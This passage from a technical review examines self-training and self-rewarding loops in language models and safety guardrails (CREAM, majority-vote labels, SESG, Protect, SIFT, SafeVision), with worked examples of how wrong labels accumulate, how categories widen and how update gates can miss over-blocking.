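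The two self-rewarding rounds trained only on the model's own pairs, 3,964 in the first and 6,942 in the second. The human examples influenced these rounds only through the starting weights, much as Komachi and colleagues' simplified Espresso used its seeds only once. But when each round stopped depended on another company's model, Claude 2, which compared successive checkpoints on 253 prompts.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Meta and two universities, reports that choosing the highest and lowest scores makes responses longer with each iteration, because the judge favours long ones. The researchers therefore treat responses with nearly the same score as equally good. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, the winner is the shortest response that scores at least

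$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max}+\rho\,S_{\min}$$

and the loser is the longest response in a similar band at the bottom. With scores from 3.0 to 4.8 and $\rho = 0.2$, the winner needs at least 4.44. A 200-word response that scores 4.5 would beat a 600-word response that scores 4.8.

The paper also gives the model a third role, meta-judge. The model judges each response 11 times, then compares pairs of these judgements and decides which follows the scoring rules more accurately. The preferred judgements become training data for the judge. The table compares this method with ordinary self-rewarding. Both start from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and use the length rule. Win rates are length-corrected percentages on AlpacaEval 2, and lengths are average character counts.

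| Round | Self-rewarding, win rate | Self-rewarding, length | Meta-rewarding, win rate | Meta-rewarding, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5 | 1,943 | 25.5 | 1,943 |
| 1 | 26.9 | 1,983 | 27.9 | 1,949 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 1,940 | 32.7 | 2,001 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 1,967 | 35.5 | 2,064 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 2,005 | 39.4 | 2,003 |

Responses grew by only about 3% over four rounds, so the rule seems to have worked. But the meta-judge preferred longer judgements, so the researchers had to filter out pairs in which the preferred judgement was too long. Having the model check its own judging did not remove the bias towards length, which affected both tasks.

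The researchers could correct for length because they already knew about the bias and length is easy to measure. A bias towards refusing is harder to correct, because a refusal is a mistake only if the request was harmless, and the same model would have to classify the request.

The gains also do not always last for four rounds. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) tested its own method and a self-judging baseline for three rounds on two models, and reports that the performance of both methods dropped in the third round. With Llama 3, the baseline's two win rates fell from 21.8% to 16.9% and from 22.4% to 19.8%. The paper suggests that using the same prompts in every round may be the cause. Meta-rewarding used a different set of 5,000 prompts each round, but neither paper isolates the effect of changing the prompts.

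### CREAM and agreement between successive models

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, suspect that such declines come from a bias that accumulates over the rounds. In a self-rewarding loop, the model has to pick the better of two responses even when they are equally good. The choice is then close to random, but the next model learns it as a real difference.

Their models have about 7 billion parameters, which they consider too small to score responses reliably in words. They calculate the score from probabilities instead:

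$$r_t(x,y)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$$

A response scores highly if training has made it much more probable than it was for the initial model $\pi_0$. In each round, the current model and its predecessor both rank the same five responses to a prompt. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well the two rankings agree:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

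Five responses make ten pairs. If the models disagree about two of them, $\tau$ is 0.6. The agreement rate $C$ is the average of $(\tau+1)/2$ over all prompts, which converts a $\tau$ of 0.6 to 0.8. The training loss then combines the model's verdict with the opposite verdict:

$$\mathcal{L}=C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^+\succ y^-)+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^-\succ y^+)$$

Here $y^+$ is the response that the current model ranks first and $y^-$ is the one it ranks last. This is label smoothing with $C$ as the target probability for $y^+$, so the models' agreement determines how much to smooth.

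Wang, He and colleagues want the model to learn less from pairs on which successive models disagree. But their algorithm averages $C$ over all prompts and applies that average to every pair, so obvious and arbitrary preferences get equally soft labels.

The paper also gives two values for CREAM's agreement rate in the first self-rewarding round, 0.73 and 0.39. The difference matters because the loss gives more weight to the reversed label when the rate is below 0.5. If 0.39 was the rate used in training, the first round trained the model to prefer the responses it had ranked last. The paper calls 0.39 acceptable and says it does not lead to heavy reliance on reversed preferences.

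The table shows average accuracy in per cent on five benchmarks of science, common-sense and mathematics questions. Round 0 is the model after training on about 3,400 human-written examples.

| Round | Llama 3, plain self-rewarding | Llama 3, CREAM | Llama 2, plain self-rewarding | Llama 2, CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| 1 | 81.0 | 81.7 | 48.0 | 48.8 |
| 2 | 80.7 | 83.4 | 40.1 | 50.5 |
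| 3 | 79.3 | 83.7 | not reported | not reported |
| 4 | 75.6 | 83.1 | not reported | not reported |
| 5 | 68.6 | 82.7 | not reported | not reported |

Plain self-rewarding made Llama 2 worse from the first round and lowered Llama 3's accuracy by more than 12 points between rounds one and five. CREAM's accuracy also fell after peaking in round three, but by less than a point. The experiment supports softer labels as a way to slow the decline. It doesn't establish that arbitrary preferences caused the decline, because softer labels would also limit the damage from any other kind of wrong label.

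Simpler ways of weakening the training signal helped less than CREAM did. After two rounds, Llama 3 reached 81.3% with a fixed amount of smoothing that the researchers chose by search. It reached the same score when they kept the model's labels unchanged and multiplied the loss by a quarter, and when they averaged the scores of three versions of the model. All three methods beat plain self-rewarding by only about half a point, while CREAM beat it by 2.7 points.

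### When both models share the error

After CREAM's second round, the new model and its predecessor had an agreement rate of 0.92, yet the method's ranking accuracy never exceeded 70%.

Suppose two models each rank 70% of pairs correctly and agree on 92% of them. Then both are right on 66% of pairs and both are wrong on 26%. Keeping only the pairs on which they agree would raise the accuracy of the labels from 70% to 72%. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on only 58% of pairs, but 84% of the labels on those pairs would be correct.

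Successive models are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because the later one starts from the earlier one's weights and trains on its verdicts. Wang, He and colleagues argue that $C$ should rarely approach zero because successive models tend to behave similarly. This similarity also makes a high $C$ weak evidence that the labels are right. If both models prefer refusals, they agree, $C$ rises and the labels become harder. The memory in ConsistRM has the same weakness.

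Low agreement between successive models is more informative than high agreement, which doesn't rule out problems. In plain self-rewarding with Llama 3, the agreement rates were 0.39 and 0.46, below the 0.5 expected from two random rankings, and the model later deteriorated. An operator could reasonably treat such a low rate as a warning.

An outside judge mainly helped the weaker model, Llama 2. In one test, Wang, He and colleagues measured each model's first-round agreement with an outside reward model rather than with its predecessor. Llama 2 then averaged 50.2% instead of 48.8%, so the round improved it rather than harming it. Llama 3 averaged 81.6% instead of 81.7%. When the outside model ranked the responses itself, with help from the benchmarks' correct answers, Llama 2 reached 59.4% after two rounds, almost nine points more than with CREAM.

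### Majority answers as labels

A model can label mathematics problems more simply, by attempting each one several times and taking its most common final answer as the label. Reinforcement learning then rewards every attempt that gave that answer. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) is one such method.

Training often uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the attempts at one problem with each other. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

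$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the right answer is 15, but five of eight attempts give 12, two give 15 and one gives 20. The two kinds of label lead to these advantages:

| Final answer | Attempts | Advantage with the majority label | Advantage with the true label |
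|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 20 | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

Training on the majority label makes the wrong answer, 12, more common and penalises the two correct attempts. 12 is then likely to win the next vote by a larger margin.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found that training on majority labels can ruin a whole run. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 and one other model on about 17,400 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose at first and then fell rapidly. The share of majority labels that were correct was already declining before accuracy fell.

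They then used the true answers to find the wrong majority labels and gave those problems no weight in training. This stabilised accuracy, which is strong evidence that the wrong labels caused the collapse. The evidence is more direct than CREAM's because the researchers removed the suspected cause and changed nothing else. In terms of the error recursion, $b$ had apparently risen above 1.

They also tested whether a limited number of true labels could repair the loop. The table gives average percentage accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

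| Training labels | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True labels for a random 20%, majority answers for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| True labels for 20% that the CARE method selects | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True labels for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

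The results in the second row are surprisingly good for a method that collapses. The paper's stated aim is to maximise the accuracy of the best checkpoint in a run, so these results probably come from a checkpoint before the collapse, which could be found only by using true labels.

CARE, proposed by Wang, Lu and colleagues, uses two small classifiers to choose which problems get true labels. True labels for a fifth of the problems, chosen this way, closed between 55% and 88% of the gap to full supervision, while the same number of labels for randomly chosen problems did almost nothing. The first classifier estimates whether each majority answer is correct and keeps those most likely to be. From the remaining problems, the second selects those where a true label would change the advantages most. This change is the distance between the two columns of advantages in the example above, which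 have one entry per attempt. It is 5.3 in that example, close to the maximum of 5.7 for eight attempts. It is zero when the majority is right, and 2.8 when no attempt is right, because no attempt is then rewarded under the true label. True labels are therefore most valuable for problems that the model sometimes solves but usually gets wrong in the same way.

CARE discards every problem that neither classifier selects. For the two larger models, it kept majority labels for 25% of the problems, obtained true labels for 20% and dropped the remaining 55%. Discarding problems seems important to its success. The random method also did better when it trained only on its true labels and left out the other 80% of problems, so the harm from wrong self-labels outweighed the benefit of correct ones.

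On a set of logic puzzles, the smallest model scored 3.6% with majority labels alone, 6.4% with a random fifth of the true labels, 21.0% with CARE and 20.9% with all the true labels. For that model and task, the researchers set CARE to use no majority labels.

### Where the votes go wrong

A majority answer is least reliable on the problems a model has the most to learn from. In *Simplify, Agree, Distill*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 attempt 29,434 mathematics problems eight times each. They counted the model as unsure on the 9,218 problems where no more than six attempts gave the same answer. They considered a vote usable if at least half of the attempts agreed.

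| Problems | No usable vote | Usable votes that were right |
|---|---|---|
| All 29,434 | 9% | 87% |
| The 9,218 on which the model was unsure | 28% | 69% |

The unsure problems accounted for about a quarter of the usable votes but roughly 60% of the wrong ones. The figures also imply that about 7% of votes were wrong even when at least seven of the eight attempts agreed. On these roughly 1,400 problems, nearly every attempt gave the same wrong answer, and no agreement threshold could remove them without also removing most of the correct votes.

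Dropping the problems the model is unsure about would raise label accuracy to about 93%, but the model would then practise mostly what it can already do. Chen and colleagues instead have the model write easier problems related to each hard one. Eight attempts at an easier problem agreed on average 77% of the time, compared with 54% for the hard problems. A teacher, which is a fixed copy of the model from before training, sees worked solutions to the easier problems and scores the attempt at the hard one by the model being trained.

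This raised average accuracy on five benchmarks by 13.2 points with the model's long reasoning mode turned off. TTRL gained 0.8 points, according to results Chen and colleagues took from another paper that used the same tests. They also offer a simple theory of why votes on easier problems are more reliable, but it assumes that the model's errors are independent. A misconception that affects both easy and hard problems would still go uncorrected.

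### Wrong labels as rewards or as targets

The effect of a wrong label also depends on how training uses it. Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*, compared two methods in speech recognition. A teacher model transcribed recordings of bank customers' calls, and a student model learned from the transcripts. In ordinary fine-tuning, each transcript is a target that the student must reproduce word for word, including its mistakes. With GRPO, the student writes four transcripts of its own, and each earns

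$$r_i=1-\text{WER}(y_i,\tilde y)$$

where $y_i$ is the student's transcript, $\tilde y$ the teacher's, and WER the word error rate, the number of word errors divided by the number of words in the teacher's transcript.

Suppose the teacher wrote "lone" where the customer said "loan". Fine-tuning on that transcript pushes the student towards "lone" every time. In reinforcement learning, if all four of the student's transcripts contain "loan", each loses the same amount of reward. Subtracting the group's average cancels the loss, so the wrong word doesn't affect which transcript training favours. It can do harm only if the student sometimes writes "lone" itself. If the student does so with a small probability $p$, the harmful part of the training signal is roughly proportional to $p$.

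The table shows the student's word error rate, in per cent, on new bank calls. Before this training, the student's rate was 66.4%. Whisper is a family of speech-recognition models.

| Source of transcripts | Error rate of the transcripts | Student, transcripts as targets | Student, transcripts as rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 26.4 | 32.1 | 14.1 |
| Whisper Large-V3 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 12.2 |
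| People | – | 10.3 | 10.8 |

With human transcripts, training on targets worked slightly better than training with rewards, so the advantage of rewards comes from their tolerance of wrong labels. Fine-tuned students copied nearly all of the teacher's mistakes. Students trained with rewards copied 27% of the mistakes in recordings with 11 or more, but 68% in recordings with only one.

Kumar, Labrak and colleagues describe the effect as "self-limiting rather than self-correcting", because any wrong word the student does produce earns a reward. The method also needs a student that can already produce the right output. A student trained only on English could not write Hindi or Hebrew script, so all its attempts were wrong and comparing them was useless. Fine-tuning the student beforehand solved that problem, but on the bank calls it removed most of the benefit. The teacher's wrong words appeared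 in 10 to 30% of the student's transcripts before fine-tuning and in more than 95% after it.

The main obstacle to applying this result to self-training is that the teacher was a different model from the student. Two models often make different mistakes, which keeps $p$ small. When a model's majority vote is wrong, the wrong label is the model's own most common answer. In the example with eight attempts, $p$ was five in eight, so GRPO reinforced the mistake instead of cancelling it. Wang, Lu and colleagues were using GRPO with labels of this kind when they observed the collapse. Kumar, Labrak and colleagues leave using the student as its own teacher to future work.

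A safety classifier would have even less protection from wrong labels, because a wrong verdict of "unsafe" contains nothing correct to learn from, whereas a transcript with one wrong word still contains many correct ones. If an outside model supplied the wrong label and all eight of the classifier's own verdicts were "safe", those verdicts would all earn the same reward and the label would have no effect. If the label came from a majority vote of the classifier's own verdicts, at least half of the eight would already be "unsafe", and unless they were unanimous, training would make the classifier more likely to answer "unsafe".

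## Labels and checks from outside the loop

A classifier can correct a mistake that most of its verdicts share only with information it did not produce, such as labels from people or another model, or a test that a new version has to pass. Sangfor combines several of these in the guardrail it sells. Ming and colleagues, some of whom work for Sangfor, call the system SESG (self-evolving safety guardrails) and describe six rounds of updates between April and June 2026.

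In SESG, the guardrail's verdicts only determine which examples enter the next training set. Others have already labelled those examples, so SESG is not pure self-training, despite its name.

### Who supplies the labels

The guardrail is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters that classifies a conversation as harmful or harmless. A round starts when Sangfor's security team confirms a threat that the guardrail has let through. The threat can be a new style of jailbreak, such as a request written in classical Chinese, or a kind of harm missing from the training data, such as help with gambling. The team spends about two hours describing the threat, stating what falls outside it, and adding at least 30 examples.

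Three outside language models then write about 4,000 labelled examples, half of them harmful. For a new jailbreak style, they rewrite plain requests that people have already labelled, and each rewrite keeps the original label. For a new kind of harm, they imitate the team's examples and write harmless texts on the same subject. In one pair, the harmful text contains advice to switch on an extractor fan during a gas leak, which can ignite the gas, and the harmless text contains advice to open the windows and leave.

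Near-boundary examples like these serve the same purpose for one topic as stop categories did for word lists. Ming and colleagues credit them with keeping false positives low, but don't report a run without them. The examples also protect only the boundary that somebody thought of. Harmless texts about gambling might not stop the guardrail from flagging questions about share trading.

A checking step then compares each label with the team's description of the threat, which the models that write the examples also use. If the description wrongly treated every question about betting odds as harmful, the examples would contain that mistake and pass the check. The security team also helps build the test set, so a guardrail that had learned the mistake could still score well.

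Human confirmation works only for failures that reach the team. Customers report some of them, and SESG also searches the traffic for messages that are unusually far from their ten nearest training examples. The team reviews any cluster of at least 30 such messages. But both triggers concern harm that the guardrail has missed, so neither would be likely to start a round if the guardrail slowly began to flag ordinary questions about fireworks.

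Fully automatic retraining triggers can also miss inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Ming and colleagues compared SESG with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains when prompts look unlike its training data. AdaptiveGuard never retrained on false claims about which country a territory belongs to, because they read like ordinary sentences. Its F1 on these claims was 18.8%, while SESG's guardrail reached 99.0% after the round devoted to them.

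### Errors that run in one direction

On an unfamiliar threat, the deployed guardrail often makes mostly one kind of mistake, either flagging harmless prompts or missing harmful ones. The starting version, v0, flagged 66.9% of the harmless role-play prompts in Sangfor's test set. On gambling, it caught only 42.6% of the harmful requests.

According to Ming and colleagues, the test sets consist of harmful messages that the guardrail missed and harmless ones that it wrongly flagged, plus some difficult harmless examples written by the team, so these are not error rates on ordinary traffic. That description can't be exact for v0, which caught 97.4% of the harmful role-play prompts. The training data for v0 did not cover gambling. Adding it was closer to a change of policy, so the result on gambling is not a sign of category drift.

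The direction of the errors matters because SESG selects its training examples by difficulty. The deployed guardrail classifies each new example eight times. An example counts as hard if at least one of the eight verdicts is wrong or their average confidence is no higher than 0.8. All other examples are easy. The new training set is

$$\mathcal{T}_n=\bigcup_{y\in\{+,-\}}\Big(H_y\cup\text{sample}\big(E_y,\ \min(\rho_y|H_y|,\,|E_y|)\big)\Big)$$

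where $H_y$ and $E_y$ are the hard and easy examples with label $y$, and the signs stand for harmful and harmless. SESG keeps every hard example. It then adds easy ones, up to half the number of hard examples on the side that the guardrail handles better and up to a quarter on the other side.

The published totals for gambling, for example, imply about 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones. The formula adds 380 easy harmful and 280 easy harmless examples, for a total of 2,740. This lowers the harmful share from 73% to 69% and increases the number of harmless examples by half.

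The table compares this choice with the alternatives, giving true and false positive rates in per cent. "Weaker side" means the label on which the deployed guardrail made more mistakes.

| Training examples from the new batch | Gambling, true positives | Gambling, false positives | Role-play, true positives | Role-play, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (v0) | 42.6 | 17.8 | 97.4 | 66.9 |
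| All 4,000 | 96.9 | 2.0 | 97.6 | 1.4 |
| Hard examples only | 89.9 | 8.8 | 89.4 | 3.1 |
| Hard, plus more easy ones from the weaker side | 96.6 | 8.0 | 95.3 | 1.4 |
| Hard, plus more easy ones from the stronger side (SESG) | 98.9 | 1.5 | 97.7 | 1.7 |

Training only on hard examples gave a false positive rate of 8.8% on gambling, compared with 1.5% for SESG's selection. Out of 399 harmless test messages, that is 35 wrongly flagged instead of six. Most of the hard gambling examples were harmful, so the training data contained too few harmless messages for the model to learn to recognise them reliably. On role-play, where most of the hard examples were harmless, training on them alone mainly made the guardrail miss more harmful messages.

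Ming and colleagues state that leaving out the easy examples lowered F1 by eight to nine points on both threats. The role-play figure seems to come from a copying error, because the F1 they give, 89.4%, is identical to the true positive rate. Calculating F1 from the two error rates and the size of the test set gives about 93.6%, a loss of roughly five points.

The results support keeping some easy examples, but they don't show that SESG's selection is more accurate than using the whole batch. It got nine more of the 756 test messages right on gambling and did no better on role-play. Its clearer benefit is a smaller training set.

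Selecting by difficulty can also concentrate labelling errors. Suppose 80 of the 4,000 examples have the wrong label and the guardrail classifies all 80 correctly. Its classifications disagree with the labels, so SESG counts them as mistakes, treats all 80 examples as hard and keeps them. Their share rises from 2.0% of the batch to 2.9% of the 2,740 selected examples. The Qwen Team instead used this kind of disagreement as a sign that the label might need correcting. SESG has to rely on its checks before the selection to remove wrong labels.

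### Restarts and retained data

Each round of SESG trains a new model from the original Qwen3 base model on all the examples retained so far. This follows the paper's more detailed account of training. Its overview instead describes training as starting from the deployed guardrail.

A restart removes whatever earlier versions learned from a bad batch, if the developer also deletes the batch. Ming and colleagues present this as a way to discard a failed round completely. But a restart does not help with a wrong label that nobody has noticed. If the label passed the checks in round two, every later model would train on it.

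LFreeDA, the malware detector that discards its self-labels after each update, avoids that problem but loses what it has learned about older threats. SESG retains what it learned in earlier rounds, at the risk of running into the same problem. Its F1 on classical Chinese jailbreaks was 96.7% in v1 and 96.2% in v6, five rounds later.

A restart also does not undo past selections. Once SESG drops an easy example, it stays out of later rounds, even if it would be hard for a later model.

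The oldest labels probably have the most influence. The data for v0 contain about 200,000 records, most of them made by the security team, while the six rounds together added between 12,000 and 17,000. If the original data stay in the training set, they outnumber the additions by more than ten to one. This makes it hard for one bad batch to move the whole boundary, but it also makes policy changes harder to implement. An operator who had just banned instructions for home-made fireworks would first have to find and relabel the old examples in which such instructions are labeled safe.

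New labels from people would add information that the seeds lack. But Taori and Hashimoto's limit on bias, which depends on the share of new labels that come from people, doesn't apply directly to SESG, where the team supplies about 30 examples and other models write thousands.

### A second labeller

Retained seeds help only if their labels are good. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) of FutureAGI, which built a guardrail for text, images and audio, tested this in *Protect* with a teacher model from outside the loop. They found that many labels in the public and private datasets they had collected seemed to depend on keywords instead of context, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro relabel the data.

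The teacher disagreed with 20.9% of the 48,218 text labels. It changed 9,738 from "failed" (a violation) to "passed", and only 341 the other way. The counts in the finished dataset suggest that the teacher removed nearly a third of the original violation labels. If the teacher was right, a self-training loop started from the original labels would have begun with categories that were much too wide, and keeping those labels in every round would have kept the categories too wide.

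However, a disagreement rate does not measure the teacher's accuracy. Gemini might be too lenient towards veiled insults, for example, and change correct labels to wrong ones. Avinash and colleagues checked samples of the proposed changes, which should have exposed frequent mistakes of this kind but could easily have missed rare ones.

The relabelling was more cautious for images. The teacher and human reviewers could add violation labels, but every original one stayed. This prevents the teacher from removing correct violation labels, but it also means that relabelling can only widen a category. The teacher's labels contradicted 2,104 of the original violation labels on images, and the rule kept all of them, including any that were wrong.

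A more serious problem is that the teacher, Gemini, apparently labelled the test data too, because the number of relabelled texts equals the training and test texts combined. If so, Protect's test score partly measures how well it learned to agree with Gemini. Protect's F1 for toxic texts was 82.7%, compared with 68.7% for WildGuard, but WildGuard had learned from different labels. Avinash and colleagues left Gemini out of the comparison because it had been the teacher, and the same concern applies, less strongly, to Protect.

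### The test a new version must pass

Labels from outside can improve a new model, but they cannot guarantee that it is better than the old one. Sangfor therefore puts a new version into use only if

$$F_1^{\text{new}}\ge 95\quad\text{and}\quad\Delta^{\text{prior}}\le 5$$

where $F_1^{\text{new}}$ is the F1 on the new threat in per cent and $\Delta^{\text{prior}}$ is the largest drop in F1, in points, on any earlier threat compared with the deployed version. If the new F1 is below 90, SESG generates another batch. In all other cases the model gets further training by reinforcement learning, with a larger penalty for missed harm than for wrong flags. After two failures, people take over. In two months SESG completed updates for 14 of 15 threats. It failed on an attack in a language for which the models that write the examples have little training data.

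The rule compares each version only with the one before it, so the score on an earlier threat could fall four points every round, or 20 points over five rounds, without blocking an update. Nothing like this happened in the six published rounds, but also comparing each new version with the best earlier score would prevent it.

Ming and colleagues also track six general benchmarks, which the rule does not use. The most relevant is XSTest, which tests whether a model treats harmless prompts as dangerous. The table gives the guardrail's F1 in per cent.

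| v0 | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.7 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 83.1 | 83.7 | 83.4 | 82.7 |

The XSTest F1 score rose by three points over six rounds, and most of the gain came by v3. When Ming and colleagues repeated the updates with three other base models, the scores rose by between one and three points. This is reasonably good evidence against a large increase in over-blocking, but it isn't conclusive, because F1 also rises when a model catches more harmful prompts, and the vendor does not report the false positive rate separately.

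The rule does not check performance on OpenAI's moderation set, where F1 fell from 77.8% to 73.8% when Sangfor added a gambling category. Most of the loss disappeared in the next round, but the rule would have allowed the update even if it hadn't.

A test also cannot detect damage to something it does not cover. In round five, the extra reinforcement learning raised F1 on all five threats that SESG had dealt with, but lowered it from 73.2% to 68.7% on harmful requests disguised as equations. Sangfor added that threat to the system only in the next round, so the loss became visible in hindsight.

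The choice of test examples can also hide over-blocking. Sangfor built three further test sets by reproducing published attacks, and v6 had an F1 between 92% and 97% on them. These sets contain only harmful prompts, so a guardrail that flagged every message would score 100%.

*A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule. Its system, SIFT, sorts business documents and is not a safety classifier. A small model handles most pages and sends those it is unsure about to a language model, whose answers become training data for the small one. A new version passes only if its F1 does not fall at all on classes the operator has marked as critical and its results do not get worse on a frozen gold set.

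The researchers, who work for the vendor FlowX.AI, tested a simplified version on news articles in four classes, with "Business" as the critical one. The first model had an accuracy of 66.1% and an F1 of 0.61 on Business. After one round with labels from a language model, accuracy rose to 71.8% and F1 on Business to 0.69, and the rule accepted the new version. The researchers then mislabeled 60% of the Business articles in the training data. F1 on Business fell to 0.35, and the rule blocked the update.

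This shows the rule can stop a severe failure. Gradual drift is harder to detect, and Răduță and colleagues did not test the system over many rounds with changing documents. They point out that an error shared by the language model and the gold set would persist, and that a gold set without examples of a new kind of document cannot reveal a decline in performance on such documents.

A classifier that has started flagging a wider category of messages can still pass a check against a correctly labeled gold set if harm is much more common in that set than in real traffic. Suppose the set contains 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages. The deployed classifier catches 450 of the harmful messages and wrongly flags five harmless ones. A new version catches 475 and wrongly flags 25. F1 on the harmful class rises from 94.2% to 95.0%, and overall accuracy from 94.5% to 95.0%, so the new version passes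 both of SIFT's checks. But its false positive rate rises from 1% to 5%, and on traffic that is almost entirely harmless, it would block nearly five times as many messages. A separate limit on the false positive rate would have kept the new version from passing.

### Who may change the labels and the policy

These tests lose their value if the system that proposes an update can also change the answers. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule against this at Uber. The company's guardrail checks whether messages to and from a customer-service agent, such as a ride-booking assistant, fall within the agent's job. The guardrail is a language model that follows written lists of permitted and forbidden intents. Updates mostly change the lists, and the model stays the same.

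An automated proposer analyzes past errors and drafts changes to the lists. It cannot alter labels, approve its own draft or change the policy in use. Uber tests the draft on three sets of examples that were not used to write it: clear-cut cases, attacks, and samples of real traffic. Uber keeps near-duplicates and messages from the same attack in the same dataset, so copies of one text cannot appear in both the drafting and the test data. If the draft passes, people review it. It then runs alongside the active policy without blocking anything, and afterwards on a limited share of traffic.

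The real traffic also needs labels. A stronger model labels it without access to the guardrail's labels, so it can't copy them. People then review cases where the two labels differ and a sample of cases where they match.

The sample of agreements can reveal mistakes that both models make. Suppose the two models agree on 9,500 of 10,000 messages and are both wrong on 190 of these. Reviewing all 500 disagreements would find none of the shared mistakes, whereas a random sample of 300 agreements would contain about six.

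None of this helps if the written boundary is wrong, because the stronger model uses it too. Uber's public benchmark cannot reveal legitimate customer needs missing from the list of permitted intents, because its labels follow the same list as the guardrail. Pal and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of legitimate messages are blocked in production, but that figure depends on the same definition of "legitimate".

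Lists can also widen a category without retraining. On the benchmark, adding a list of forbidden intents to the refined list of permitted ones raised the guardrail's block rate on legitimate messages from 3.6% to 8.2%. The guardrail also caught more attacks, so a test on attacks alone would make the addition look like an improvement. A proposer that had just studied missed attacks might well suggest such an addition.

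*SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier for harmful images, revising the written policy, the training data and the model together. In each round, the model trains on the current data and then classifies a validation set. GPT-4o examines the mistakes and, if they involve content that the policy does not define, rewrites the policy. Four models, including the one in training, then vote on whether each training image fits its category under the new wording, and the system discards images with too little support.

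The voting weight of the model in training grows each round, which weakens the outside check. In round $t$, its weight is $w\sqrt{t}$, and the other three models split the rest equally. Suppose $w$ is 0.25 and an image needs a total weight of 0.6 to be kept. In round one, all four models have a weight of 0.25, so any three can keep an image. By round four, the model in training has a weight of 0.5 and the others have about 0.17 each. The three outside models can then no longer keep an image without its vote, but it can keep one with the vote of any one of them. Xu and colleagues justify the increase by arguing that the model becomes more accurate, but the weight would grow in the same way if the model had become confident in a mistake.

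The definition could then change to match the classifier's errors. Suppose SafeVision classifies photographs of quarry blasting as violence, and the policy does not mention industrial explosions. GPT-4o could add that they are harmless, which would correct SafeVision, or it could add "explosions" to the definition of violence. After the second change, the images would fit their category, and the measured error would fall even though SafeVision had not changed. In the notation used earlier for category drift, $c$ would have moved towards $h$.

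There is no evidence that this happened in SafeVision. The procedure rewrites the policy only for undefined content, and it uses GPT-4o to do so rather than the model in training. But GPT-4o works from that model's mistakes, and unlike Uber's process, the steps Xu and colleagues describe do not require a person to approve the new wording.

SafeVision improved quickly in the first two rounds, and by the fourth the filter was removing less than 1% of the images. These results could mean that the remaining data were clean, or only that the model, the policy and the data had become consistent with each other.

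A separate set of 2,863 hand-labelled images provides a better check. SafeVision classified 91.3% correctly, compared with 75.8% for GPT-4o, so its classifications are unlikely to have diverged from human judgement in general. However, the test supplies its own category definitions to the model, so it cannot show whether the meaning of the training policy changed during training. Checking that would require people to label the same images under the first and last versions of the policy, then decide whether they had intended each difference.

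## How to detect that a category has widened

Having people relabel the same images under two versions of a policy is slow, so operators look for quicker signs that a category has moved. The classifier's confidence and its rate of agreement with its training labels don't help much in detecting drift in a self-training loop, although they require no extra work to collect.

### Agreement and confidence

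Suppose a classifier is meant to flag instructions for making explosives, but one version labels 200 questions about quarry blasting as harmful, and the next version trains on those labels. The new version will agree with almost all of them because it was trained to reproduce them. Average confidence may also stay the same. If the harm score of each question rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the classifier goes from 90% confident that the question is safe to 90% confident that it is harmful.

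Confidence can stay fairly high even when a classifier has stopped working. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic news comments from their embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents a text. They left the classifier unchanged and added noise to the embeddings of the test comments, to imitate an update of the language model underneath. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. It fell from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing. Mean confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. (Two other figures in the paper imply nearly 80%.)

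The noise moves many comments across the boundary without pulling their scores towards the middle, so the classifier's confidence stays high. An operator would probably notice a 12-point fall in average confidence, but could not tell from it that the classifier's labels were now no better than guesses.

This experiment changed the inputs to a fixed classifier. No model trained on its own labels, so the collapse does not measure the effect of self-training. The change was also larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They equate a noise level of 0.02 with a rotation of about 1 degree, which is right if they add one small vector to every embedding. But in their main formula the noise is independent in each of 896 dimensions, so its total length is about 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding, and the rotation is about 31 degrees. Adding the same vector to every embedding should shift all the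 scores by nearly the same amount and leave their order almost intact, so the collapse they also report for that case is surprising. They list the size of the change in real model updates as unknown.

### Running every version on the same messages

When the flag rate on live traffic rises, either the messages or the classifier may have changed. An operator can rule out the first explanation by running every new version of the classifier on a fixed archive, say 100,000 messages from before the loop began. The loop must never train on the archive, or later versions will partly reproduce the labels they learned there.

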